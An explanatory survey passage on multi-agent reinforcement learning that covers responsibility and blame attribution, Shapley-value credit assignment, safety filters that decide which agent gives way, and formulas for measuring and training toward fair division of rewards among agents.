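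During training, Teng and colleagues' method, CARGO, requires the more responsible cars to reduce their risk by more, but never by more than a single policy update can achieve. In dense traffic, CARGO completed 31.0% of episodes successfully, against 18.7% for the best alternative, and its crash rate was 56% lower than that of the safest alternative. Most episodes still failed, many because the cars never finished merging. CARGO also changes the reward and the update rule, so this comparison doesn't show how much the division of blame contributed.

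The safe reference policy also has a weakness, because it stays close to the car's current policy and so gives little weight to actions that the car almost never takes. If a reckless car brakes in only one case in a million, the reference may barely include braking, and the car then seems to have had no safer option.

### Causal tests after an accident

Training needs only a rough signal over thousands of episodes, but an investigator wants to know who caused a particular accident. The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an action caused the outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it.

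This test works poorly when agents react to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison, but the victim survives. Under a widely used definition, which can hold some facts at their actual values, the antidote caused the survival because the poison would have been fatal without it, even though the assassin would not have added the poison if there had been no antidote.

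Triantafyllou and colleagues add to the causal model what each agent knew when it acted, so their definition can account for the conditions under which the agent chose. They tested older definitions on Goofspiel, a card game used as a benchmark. In most games with 12 actions in total, the widely used definition conflicted with their new requirement for at least two of the actions. Correcting this and a related problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how the degrees were calculated.

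Their methods also prevent an agent from lowering its responsibility by making more mistakes. If an agent's blame shrank as the number of its actions that would have to change grew, an agent that made five mistakes might look less responsible than one that made a single mistake.

Finding causes takes a lot of computation because any combination of actions may be a cause, and 12 actions have 4,095 combinations. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find causes with less computation.

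An action can also affect the outcome through other agents' later actions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. The clinician follows the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled it, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. About 54% of that effect comes from the change in the patient's condition and the other 46% from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, which blaming the clinician's decision alone would miss.

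Like counterfactual measures of harm, all of these tests depend on a causal model. Several models can fit the same records equally well but differ in what they predict would have happened, so researchers have to add assumptions to choose between them.

### Who has to give way

A safety filter has to divide responsibility before anything has gone wrong. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, define responsibility as how far an agent departs from what it wants to do in order to keep everyone safe. Leaving out some small terms, their filter for two agents chooses the actions u₁ and u₂ that minimise

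γ₁ (u₁ − desired u₁)² + γ₂ (u₂ − desired u₂)²

subject to a barrier condition. A larger weight γ makes it more costly to change that agent's action, so the agent gives way less.

Two robots are 3 m apart and may close the gap by at most 1 m in the next step. Each would otherwise advance 0.8 m, so together they must give up 0.6 m. With equal weights, each gives up 0.3 m. With weights of 2 and 1, the first gives up 0.2 m and the second 0.4 m. The two divisions are equally safe, as long as both robots comply.

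Researchers can set such weights by hand or learn them from people. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) learn from data how much responsibility each agent takes in a given situation, instead of assuming that everyone else will behave as badly as possible. Their allocation is zero when agents share the work evenly, positive for an agent that does more and negative for one that does less. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) studies how much of the collision avoidance each person's behaviour reflects.

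Nobody can observe responsibility directly, so Remy and colleagues adjust the weights until the filter reproduces the movements drivers actually made. They learn a range of possible allocations for each scene, because the same meeting at a junction may end with either driver going first. The result depends on a guess about what each driver wanted. A driver who slowed down to look for a parking space may seem considerate if the guess was that they wanted to keep a constant speed.

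Learned weights also reflect what people do, which is a poor guide to what they owe each other. If drivers of small cars usually give way to lorries, a filter trained on their behaviour will reproduce that custom. Copying it may still be safer for an autonomous car on a public road, because other drivers expect it.

An agent that always gives way gives up some of its own return to keep everyone safe. A simple measure of this burden is the return the agent would get if others always gave way to it, minus the return it actually gets. At the junction, a car that goes second gets 6 instead of 10, so if car 1 always goes first, the burdens are 0 for car 1 and 4 for car 2 per meeting. If the cars take turns, each has an average burden of 2 per meeting.

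The weights in the filter don't measure this burden, because they apply to changes in movement. Losing 0.4 m may not matter to an idle robot but may make a busy one miss a deadline. Team results can also hide the burden. In SafeDiSTL, all agents share one reward, so no agent has a separate return that could show its loss. Teng and colleagues give each car its own reward, but the six measures in their main comparison, such as the crash rate and the average speed of all vehicles, don't show whether the same cars keep braking for the others.

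A designer could even out the burden by raising the weight of whichever agent had recently given way more. In the corridor, swapping the weights at the next meeting would bring each robot's total to 0.6 m. This requires a record that both robots can rely on. It also won't work if one robot can't brake as hard as the other, because the more agile robot then has to yield more regardless of what happened last time.

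### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing credit is the **Shapley value**, from cooperative game theory. If agents join a team one at a time, the amount each adds to what the team can earn may depend on who has already joined. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible joining orders.

Suppose robot A earns 4 alone, robot B earns 2 alone, and together they earn 10.

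| Order | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A joins first | 4 | 6 |
| B joins first | 8 | 2 |
| Average | **6** | **4** |

The general formula for n agents, where v(S) is what a group S can earn, is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S and i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

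A simpler rule would credit each agent with what the team would lose without it. A would then get 8 and B would get 6, which adds up to 14 when there is only 10 to divide. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions: the shares always add up to the total, agents with equal contributions get equal shares, and each agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group and never falls when those amounts rise.

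#### Using it to train agents

The same formula works on a critic's estimates. The algorithm estimates the expected return if only some agents take their chosen actions in the present state, rather than what a group would earn over a whole task. The resulting shares, called Shapley Q-values, give each agent a signal about its own action at each step, whereas the team reward is the same for every agent. The designer still has to decide what the remaining agents do, because a robot carrying a package, for example, can't be removed partway through the task.

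Zheng and colleagues describe several related methods. STAS (2023) spreads an episode's return over time, then uses the Shapley value to divide it among the agents. COMA (2018) is closer to the simpler rule. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares an agent's action with the average over the actions it could have taken. COMA thus avoids the main computational burden of the exact Shapley value, which requires an estimate for every possible group of agents. There are 1,024 groups for 10 agents and more than a billion for 30.

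None of this gives an agent much credit for helping a teammate act well later. To reward such help, Teng and colleagues multiply an agent's influence on a teammate's next action by that action's value to the team. If car A slows down and this raises the probability that car B merges from an average of 0.2 to 0.6, the influence is log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1. If merging is worth 5 more to the team than B's usual behaviour, A receives a bonus of about 5.5, before an adjustment for the model's uncertainty. If merging is worse for the team than B's usual behaviour, A receives a penalty instead.

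#### Using it to assign blame

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses the Shapley value to divide blame for the return a team lost by not acting optimally. A group's value is how much its members could have improved the return if everyone else had kept behaving as they did.

They prove that no rule can have all four of these properties:

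- The blame adds up to the whole loss.
- Agents who could have made the same difference get the same blame.
- An agent who could never have made a difference gets none.
- An agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that helps the team, or does it no harm, while the others stay the same.

The Shapley value has the first three, so it lacks the fourth. A driver and a supervisor who can take over the controls show what this means, with invented returns for the team:

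| | Supervisor trusts the driver | Supervisor takes over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Driver is careful** | 10 | 4 |
| **Driver is careless** | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the driver is careless. If the supervisor trusts the driver, the team loses 10 compared with the best outcome, and the Shapley value assigns 9 to the driver and 1 to the supervisor. If the supervisor takes over, the loss falls to 8, with 5 assigned to the driver and 3 to the supervisor. The supervisor's blame triples even though taking over was the right choice, because it would have wasted the efforts of a careful driver. A supervisor trained to minimise its own blame would therefore learn to leave even a careless driver in control.

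Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a grid world where one agent could override another. Under the Shapley value, the overriding agent didn't get the least blame when it had a correct model of its partner.

Blaming each agent for what it alone could have improved avoids this problem, but the total blame can be more or less than the loss. In a second experiment, four agents fail a task because none of them takes the required action. If one agent would have been enough, each receives blame for the full loss, so the total is four times the loss. If the task needed two, no agent could have prevented the failure alone, so none receives any blame. The Shapley value assigns exactly the full loss in both cases. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise that never assigns more than the loss but often assigns less.

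Another way to define the groups is to assume, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does, that agents outside the group would have acted to make the bad outcome as unlikely as possible. This compares an agent with an ideal team instead of the one it had. The assumption seems reasonable when everyone wanted to avoid the outcome, but less so for a supervisor whose job is to deal with careless drivers.

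### Whether pay by contribution is fair

The case for rewarding agents by contribution is strongest when they have different owners. Suppose robot A could earn 8 alone, robot B could earn nothing alone, and together they earn 10. An equal split gives each owner 5, so A's owner would earn more by working alone. The Shapley value gives 9 to A and 1 to B, so both owners gain by cooperating. It also gives nothing to an agent that adds nothing, which discourages free riding.

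But an agent's contribution depends heavily on things it didn't choose. Suppose a job worth 12 needs one robot with a gripper and one with a cart, and the team has one gripper robot and two cart robots. The Shapley value gives 8 to the gripper robot and 2 to each cart robot. If the team instead has two gripper robots and one cart robot, each gripper robot gets 2 and the cart robot gets 8. A gripper robot can therefore receive 8 or 2 for the same work, depending on which other robots the designer put on the team. A larger battery or a starting position nearer the loading dock can also increase a robot's share.

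The shares don't necessarily keep the team together either. In the team with one gripper and two carts, the gripper and one cart receive 10 between them but could earn 12 without the other cart.

Rewarding agents by their contribution also works poorly when an agent yields to others. If contribution is measured against what would happen without the agent, a robot that waits at every doorway gets no credit for waiting, because its absence would have left the doorway just as clear. If contribution is measured against what would happen if the robot didn't wait, it gets credit for every collision it avoids, but a heavier robot gets more credit for the same behavior because it would have done more damage.

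These objections matter less when the shares are only a learning signal. In a team game, the robots don't keep their rewards, so a robot that receives a cost of 1.2 while the others receive 0.3 is no worse off. The algorithm just uses the numbers to determine whose policy to change. Triantafyllou and colleagues likewise distinguish their aim of evaluating agents fairly from credit assignment, which is meant to help agents learn.

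A signal that helps agents learn can still be an unfair way to divide reward. COMA's comparison gives zero, on average, to an agent that acts as well as it usually does, however good that is, so an excellent robot whose behavior never varies would get no credit. Conversely, penalizing three robots equally for a collision taught them almost nothing about moving the package safely in the transport task, though equal penalties may look fair.

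An owner of several robots can therefore train them on one set of shares and use another to divide the benefits among the people they serve. The two sets can't be kept separate when each agent has its own owner. The owners will train their agents on whatever they expect to be paid, so the rule for dividing the earnings also shapes what the agents learn.

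## Measuring whether rewards are shared fairly

Owners who want to divide benefits fairly, or to check whether trained agents already do so, need a way to compare divisions. Suppose three joint policies give three agents these returns: A = (12, 6, 3), B = (6, 6, 6) and C = (9, 7, 4). A has the largest total, 21, and B gives every agent the same return. C has a total of 20 and a narrower spread than A.

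Which way of sharing rewards counts as fairest depends on the formula used to measure fairness. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) describes two approaches. One uses welfare functions, in which a larger total can make up for a less even split. The other measures evenness separately and then combines it with the total.

### Welfare functions

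The simplest welfare function is the sum of the agents' returns. It follows the utilitarian idea that a unit of reward counts the same whoever receives it, and A scores highest with 21. The minimum follows the egalitarian idea that a group does only as well as its worst-off member, and B scores highest with 6. But because the minimum depends only on the lowest return, it gives (2, 10, 10) and (2, 2, 18) the same score, although the first is much more even. Leximin refines the minimum by breaking such ties, comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on.

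The product of the returns, also called Nash welfare, lies between the two. Doubling any one agent's return doubles the score, so equal proportional gains count equally. A and B both have a product of 216, and C has 252. A high total can still outweigh an unequal split. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, returns of (10, 1) score 10, while returns of (3, 3) score 9.

**Alpha-fairness** covers all three ideas with one adjustable number, α. The group's score is the sum of U(x) over the agents' returns x, where

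U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log x if α = 1

An extra unit of return for an agent that already has x adds about x^(−α) to the score. With α = 0, every unit counts the same, so the score is the sum of the returns. With α = 1, an extra unit for an agent with 3 counts four times as much as one for an agent with 12, and the score ranks policies the same way as the product of the returns. With α = 2, it counts sixteen times as much. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. Among the three policies, A scores highest when α is below about 0.5, C when it is between about 0.5 and 1.9, and B when it is above that.

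The **generalised Gini welfare function** weights agents by rank instead. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and computes

w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + w_Nu₍N₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_N

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest return. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits the function to a 1981 paper by Weymark. Weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give A a score of 9, C 9.75 and B 10.5. But the designer could also choose 1, 0.7 and 0.5, which would put C first, or 1, 0.9 and 0.8, which would put A first.

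Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set three requirements for calling a welfare function fair:

- **Impartiality.** Swapping two agents' returns doesn't change the score.
- **Equity.** Moving some return from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.
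- **Efficiency.** If some agents gain and nobody loses, the score rises.

The sum doesn't meet the equity requirement. Moving 2 from the first agent in A to the third gives (10, 6, 5), which still adds up to 21, whereas the product rises from 216 to 300. The minimum doesn't meet the efficiency requirement, because it stays the same when only the better-off agents gain. If all returns are positive, the product and alpha-fairness with any α above 0 meet all three requirements. So does the generalised Gini function if its weights are positive and strictly decreasing. Many formulas therefore remain, and Zimmer and colleagues leave the choice among them to the designer.

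### Evenness by itself

**Jain's index** is the most common measure of evenness in the works discussed here. Raj Jain and colleagues proposed it for computer networks in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*:

(x₁ + … + x_N)² / ( N · (x₁² + … + x_N²) )

The index equals 1 when everyone has the same amount. If k of N agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, it equals k/N. For example, if ten of a hundred people receive $2 each and the others receive nothing, the index is 0.1.

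Intermediate values are harder to interpret. Returns of (1, 1, 1, 3) have an index of 0.75, which may sound fairly even, although one agent gets three times as much as each of the others. The lowest possible value, reached when one agent gets everything, also depends on team size. It is 0.5 for two agents and 0.1 for ten, so a threshold chosen for one team may not suit a team of a different size.

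The **Gini coefficient**, which economists use for income, adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and divides by the total:

Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / ( 2N · Σᵢ xᵢ )

Unlike Jain's index, the Gini coefficient is 0 for perfect equality and rises with inequality. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a framework for defining fairness measures, inverts it so that a higher value means a fairer distribution. The generalised Gini function is named after this coefficient. With three agents and weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the function equals the average return times one minus the coefficient. For A, that is 7 × (1 − 0.286) = 5.

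The **coefficient of variation** (CV) is the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean. If the standard deviation is calculated with N in the denominator, Jain's index equals 1 / (1 + CV²), so the two measures always rank sets of returns the same way by fairness. Reuel and Ma use N − 1 instead, which gives a slightly larger CV. The Gini coefficient can disagree with both measures. For example, returns of (3, 3, 10, 10) are more even than (1, 1, 1, 3) according to Jain's index (0.78 against 0.75), but less even according to the Gini coefficient (0.27 against 0.25).

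The table adds a fourth joint policy, D, which gives every agent 2.

| Measure | A (12, 6, 3) | B (6, 6, 6) | C (9, 7, 4) | D (2, 2, 2) | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 21 | 18 | 20 | 6 | A |
| Minimum | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Product | 216 | 216 | 252 | 8 | C |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | −0.583 | −0.500 | −0.504 | −1.500 | B |
| Generalised Gini, weights 1, ½, ¼ | 9 | 10.5 | 9.75 | 3.5 | B |
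| Jain's index | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | B and D |
| Gini coefficient (lower is more even) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | B and D |
| Coefficient of variation (lower is more even) | 0.53 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | B and D |

All three measures of evenness rate D as highly as B, although every agent is worse off under D. Even the worst-off agent under A does better than anyone under D. A group can become more equal by making its better-off members worse off, which philosophers call the levelling-down problem. If the first agent in A lost half its return, leaving (6, 6, 3), Jain's index would rise from 0.78 to 0.93 without any agent being better off.

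This is why Zimmer and colleagues include efficiency in their definition of fairness. They object to an earlier training method based on the coefficient of variation because a low coefficient doesn't guarantee an efficient result. Evenness alone would be a poor training objective, but a measure of it is still useful in a report if it appears with the total or the minimum. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, for instance, reports the Gini index together with the total number of apples the agents collected.

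### Envy and differences between groups

A division is envy-free if no agent, judging by its own reward function, would prefer another agent's share, even if their returns differ. Suppose robot 1 would earn 8 on an indoor route and 3 outdoors, while robot 2 would earn 2 indoors and 5 outdoors. If robot 1 works indoors and robot 2 outdoors, their returns are 8 and 5, but neither would gain by swapping. If both would earn more indoors, whichever works outdoors will envy the other unless they take turns.

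To check for envy, a designer needs to know what each agent would earn in the others' places, and can't learn this from the returns alone. The check is probably easiest when the agents divide tasks or territories among themselves. In many Markov games, each agent's return depends on everyone's actions, so it isn't clear what one agent's share is.

Other definitions compare groups. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a city where people drive some cars and AI drives the rest. The AI cars find better routes and coordinate with each other. The paper treats having a human driver as a protected attribute, meaning one that shouldn't lower a car's expected reward.

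**Demographic parity** requires equal outcomes for agents with and without a given attribute, such as a human driver. **Conditional statistical parity** requires this only among agents that share some legitimate factor, such as the car's top speed. Suppose slow cars earn 4 and fast cars earn 8, whoever drives them. If three of the four human-driven cars are slow and three of the four AI-driven cars are fast, human-driven cars earn 5 on average and AI-driven cars earn 7. This violates demographic parity but satisfies conditional statistical parity, because cars with the same top speed earn the same amount. The designer has to decide whether speed is a legitimate reason for the difference or part of the disadvantage.

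La Malfa and colleagues compare only agents that are alike in every other attribute, even for demographic parity, so this example satisfies both conditions by their definition. Their score for violations adds up signed differences, which can cancel out. If a human driver earned 2 more than an AI when both drove fast cars and 2 less when both drove slow ones, the score would be zero even though their rewards were unequal in both cases.

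They also adapt **counterfactual fairness**, which compares each agent's expected reward with what it would be if the protected attribute were switched. In their formal definition, the agents keep the same policies after the switch. A human driver's disadvantage from worse route planning wouldn't show up, because the car would keep taking the same routes.

Parity between groups also allows large differences within them. If two human drivers earn 1 and 11 while two AI cars earn 6 each, both groups average 6.

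### What the agents share, and who receives it

All these formulas work on any list of numbers, so the designer has to decide what the numbers stand for. Jain and colleagues show how much this choice matters with a model of users who send data over the same network path. Each user has a limit on how many unconfirmed packets it can have in transit at once. All users have the same response time whatever their limits are, but the amount of data each can send is proportional to its limit. If two users have limits of 1 and 3, Jain's index is 1.0 for response time and 0.8 for data sent.

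MARL research usually measures fairness by comparing agents' **rewards**, but agents can receive equal rewards while having unequal **workloads**. *FairTest* gives the example of a fleet of service robots that completes every request while one robot stays idle. Customers may not notice, but the other robots wear out faster. Equal workloads don't guarantee equal rewards either, since one robot may get all the high-reward jobs.

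**Opportunity** means access to something that helps an agent earn reward, such as a charging station, a right of way or a favourable role. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study who gets to move first. In their example, X prefers a film and Y prefers the ballet, but both would rather go together than separately. Whoever moves first chooses the outing and gets 2, while the other follows and gets 1. Over ten rounds, X gets 20 and Y gets 10 if X always leads, but each gets 15 if they alternate.

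Taking turns equalises the returns only because leading is worth the same to both. Suppose leading is worth 3 to X and 2 to Y, and following is still worth 1 to each. Over twelve rounds, equal turns would give X 24 and Y 18. Both would get 20 if X led four times and Y led eight. The designer therefore has to choose between equal chances to lead and equal returns.

The recipients may be the system's users rather than its agents. Zimmer and colleagues calculate fairness over users, such as drivers waiting at traffic lights, and treat fairness among agents as a special case. In this example the traffic lights are the agents, and sharing the work evenly among them would do little for a driver stuck on a side road.

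### When all agents share one reward

Maisonhaute and colleagues write that fairness is irrelevant in fully cooperative settings because every agent has the same reward function. If each of N agents has a return of U, the product of their returns is U^N, and maximising it is the same as maximising U as long as U isn't negative. Jain's index is always 1 when U is positive, so there seems to be no unfairness to measure.

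In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021) found that a team whose members all receive the same reward can still produce very unequal outcomes. They trained three pursuers to catch an evader and gave each the team's total reward. The pursuers learned to drive the evader towards one pursuer, which made most of the captures.

These claims concern different quantities. Maisonhaute and colleagues refer to the reward each agent receives, which is equal by design, while Grupen and colleagues record which agent earned it. A simulated pursuer loses nothing when a teammate makes the capture, so the outcome is unfair only if there is some other reason to care which agent makes it. It would matter if captures damaged the robots, or if each robot had its own owner who was paid per capture. Users may also get unequal results even when the agents' rewards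 are equal, as drivers do at traffic lights. The claim that fairness is irrelevant therefore holds for the training signal, but not for workload, risk or the people the agents serve.

Grupen and colleagues' measure, *team fairness*, requires zero mutual information between the agents' identities and the distribution of reward, so knowing an agent's identity doesn't help predict its reward. This measure also permits levelling down. When the pursuers were too slow to catch much, their fairness scores improved, an outcome Grupen and colleagues describe as technically fairer but less desirable.

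### Fair on average or fair every time

A fairness measure can give different results for expected and actual returns. Suppose two agents toss a coin for a prize of 10. Each has an expected return of 5, so Jain's index of the expected returns is 1. But after every toss, one agent has 10 and the other has 0, so the index of the actual returns is 0.5. The product of the expected returns is 25, while the product of the actual returns is always 0.

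Most of the definitions above use expected returns. Zimmer and colleagues apply the welfare function to each user's expected return, and *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) applies a fairness function to the agents' value functions. *FairTest* instead calculates Jain's index for each episode and counts the episode as a failure if the index is at or below a threshold. A policy can therefore be perfectly fair in expected returns and still fail *FairTest*'s check in every episode.

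If returns are non-negative and Jain's index is at least 0.9 in every episode, it is also at least 0.9 for the average returns. Fairness in every episode is therefore a stricter requirement than fairness on average.

Whether to insist on fairness within each episode depends on how often the same agents meet. After 100 coin tosses, a typical result might be 55 wins to 45, which gives a fairness index of 0.99 for the accumulated returns. An owner whose robot takes part in thousands of episodes can probably accept a fair lottery. A driver who crosses a city once, during an emergency, benefits little if delays even out across drivers.

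Requiring fairness every time can also waste a prize that the agents can't split. Suppose two agents each get 1 for taking part, and the prize is worth 10. If one of them wins the prize, the returns are (11, 1) and the index is 0.59. If neither takes it, the returns are (1, 1) and the index is 1. A rule that the index must stay above 0.9 would make the agents give up the prize.

An agent's total reward for an episode can hide unfairness because it doesn't show when the agent earned its rewards. An agent that earns nothing in the first half and catches up in the second has the same total as one that earns steadily. If the late earner runs out of battery halfway through, it may never catch up. Episode length is usually a technical choice, but it also sets the period over which rewards have to even out.

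### Rewards on different scales

Adding or comparing returns assumes that a point means the same for every agent. Reward functions don't guarantee this. A designer could multiply one agent's reward by 4 without changing which policy is best for that agent. If this happened to the third agent, the three joint policies would look quite different:

| Measure | A (12, 6, 12) | B (6, 6, 24) | C (9, 7, 16) | Best before | Best now |
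| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 30 | 36 | 32 | A | B |
| Minimum | 6 | 6 | 7 | B | C |
| Product | 864 | 864 | 1,008 | C | C |
| Jain's index | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.88 | B | A |

Only the product keeps its ranking, because the change multiplies every score by 4. Jain and colleagues list independence of scale as an advantage of their index, but that independence holds only when every agent's amount changes by the same factor, as when a network switches from kilobytes to megabytes.

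The product has a different weakness in that it depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 to every return makes the products 4,576 for A, 4,096 for B and 4,522 for C, so A now comes first. In an episode of fixed length, a designer could do this by giving each agent a small bonus at every step, without changing what any agent should do. Jain's index also rises when every agent gets the same bonus, from 0.78 to 0.95 for A, although the gaps between agents don't change. Jain and colleagues consider this desirable, which is reasonable for money, since a gap of $9 matters less to people who have more. It is harder to justify when the zero of the reward function is arbitrary.

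Designers can put rewards on a common scale, for example by dividing each agent's return by the most it could earn. This is also a judgement about fairness, because it treats an agent that earns 5 out of a possible 10 as equally well off as one that earns 50 out of a possible 100. If the returns stand for something measurable, such as minutes of waiting or units of energy, comparing those quantities directly is probably safer. Envy-freeness doesn't require a common scale, because it compares each agent's prospects using only that agent's own reward function.

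### Negative returns

Many environments punish agents, so returns can be negative, and some fairness formulas then give absurd or undefined results. The product of returns is 100 for two agents with −10 each, but only 25 for two agents with 5 each. The logarithm in alpha-fairness is undefined for zero and negative numbers. If one agent has 10 and the other −10, Jain's index is 0, although its minimum for two agents should be 0.5. The Gini coefficient requires division by zero in the same case. Jain and colleagues state that all amounts must be non-negative, and *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) defines Jain's index only for such amounts.

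Researchers don't always follow this condition. *FairTest* uses Jain's index in a game where three predators chase a prey and each predator's reward at every step is minus its distance from the prey. Suppose the third predator falls behind and the returns are −1, −1 and −10. The index is 0.47, which reflects the uneven returns. If all three stay further away and each loses another 9, the returns are −10, −10 and −19, and the index rises to 0.90. The episode then looks much fairer, although every predator is doing worse and the gaps between their returns haven't changed.

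The Gini coefficient for the first set of returns is −0.5. A lower coefficient should mean a more even split, so this score would be better than the 0 given to perfect equality. The sum, the minimum and the generalised Gini function still work with negative returns. A designer can use the other formulas by first measuring each return from a meaningful zero, such as the worst outcome an agent could have, but the scores will then depend on the zero chosen.

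### Equality, need and desert

Even when the numbers are comparable and positive, the designer has to decide what to equalize. Suppose two robots have to share 12 units of battery charge. The first needs 20 units to finish its work and has made one delivery. The second needs 10 and has made three.

| Principle | First robot | Second robot | What the robots have equal amounts of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
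| Equality | 6 | 6 | Charge |
| Need | 8 | 4 | Charge per unit needed (0.4) |
| Desert | 3 | 9 | Charge per delivery made (3) |

Jain's index is 1 in each row if the designer applies it to the quantity in the last column. Jain and colleagues separated choosing what to measure from measuring how equal it is, and their formula covers only the second step. They suggest, for example, measuring the fraction of its demand that each user receives, which corresponds to need. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) applies both Jain's index and the Gini coefficient to reward per contribution, which corresponds to desert.

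The Shapley value is also a rule of desert, since it rewards agents for what they add. Reuel and Ma describe another such rule, *calibrated fairness*, for a learner that repeatedly chooses among candidates. The learner must choose each candidate as often as that candidate would be the best. If one worker would do a job best 70% of the time and another 30%, they should get 70% and 30% of the jobs, rather than equal shares.

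Reuel and Ma note that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, and that researchers have no structured way to decide which one suits a given problem. In the battery example, no division satisfies more than one of the principles. Dividing by need seems natural if both robots carry medicine to patients, and dividing by desert if their owners compete for customers. Zimmer and colleagues require impartiality, which assumes that all users are identical and so leaves out any difference in need or desert that the designer hasn't already built into the returns.

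## Training a team to share rewards fairly

A designer who controls a whole team can train every agent on the same fair objective. The agents then maximise a welfare function of their returns, W(J₁, …, J_N), such as the product or alpha-fairness, instead of the sum J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N.

### How a welfare function changes the gradient

The chain rule gives the new direction of training:

∇W = (∂W/∂J₁) ∇J₁ + … + (∂W/∂J_N) ∇J_N

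Each ∇Jᵢ is the ordinary policy gradient for agent i's return, and the welfare function only sets its weight. If W is the sum of the returns, every weight is 1. Under alpha-fairness, agent i's weight is Jᵢ^(−α), so with α = 1 and returns of 12, 6 and 3, the weights are 1/12, 1/6 and 1/3.

Suppose a small change to the joint policy makes the first agent lose three times as much as the third agent gains. The total falls, but welfare rises, because 1/3 − 3 × 1/12 is positive. If the first agent loses five times as much as the third gains, welfare falls too.

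In an actor-critic method, the designer can train one critic per agent and combine the advantages with the same weights:

A_fair = A₁/12 + A₂/6 + A₃/3

All three agents learn from this combined advantage, so the first agent learns to take less reward when that helps the third agent enough. The weights change during training. Once the returns reach (9, 7, 4), the third agent's return counts 2.25 times as much as the first agent's, down from four times.

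Under the generalised Gini function, the size of the gap between agents doesn't affect the weights, but the weights change abruptly when two agents swap ranks. The minimum puts all the weight on the worst-off agent, so effects on the other two don't influence training.

When weights depend on returns, the algorithm has to estimate those returns, and errors in the estimates can bias the weights. Suppose half of its estimates of the third agent's return are 1 and the other half are 5. The estimates average to the correct value, 3, but the resulting weights average 0.6 instead of 0.33. The bias grows as returns approach zero or as α rises.

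### When the best action depends on the past

Suppose a team can give one unit of reward to one of two agents in each of two rounds, and the state doesn't record which agent received the first unit. The table compares three policies by the product of the two agents' returns.

| Policy | Returns in an episode | Product of expected returns | Average product of actual returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
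| Always choose agent 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in each round | (1, 1) half the time, otherwise (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Give the second unit to whoever missed the first | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Only the last policy splits the reward evenly in every episode, and it needs a memory of the first round.

This breaks dynamic programming, the standard way to compute a best policy. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the episode and finds one best action for each state, which assumes that the best action doesn't depend on how the agents reached that state. The assumption holds for a sum, because past rewards add the same amount to every option, but not for the product. In the second round, giving the unit to agent 2 makes the product 1 if agent 1 received the first unit, but 0 if agent 2 did.

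A designer can fix this by adding each agent's running total to the state, but the number of states then grows quickly. For example, ten agents can divide 100 units in about 4.3 trillion ways.

If the aim is only to make expected returns fair, the agents don't need memory here, since the coin toss already achieves the best possible score. They do need to randomise, but dynamic programming normally picks a single best action. Policy gradient methods adjust action probabilities, so they can find the coin toss.

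Ju and colleagues (2023) study this version of the problem when the agents don't know the environment's transition probabilities. They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and joint action. Expected returns are linear in these frequencies, so if the welfare function is concave, like the sum of the logarithms of the returns, the problem becomes convex and any local optimum is also a global one. Their algorithm keeps a set of environments that fit the data so far and plans within that set. They prove that its regret, the total shortfall from the best fair policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. But the exact calculation has to cover every joint action, so it suits only small problems.

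### Separate policies for efficiency and fairness

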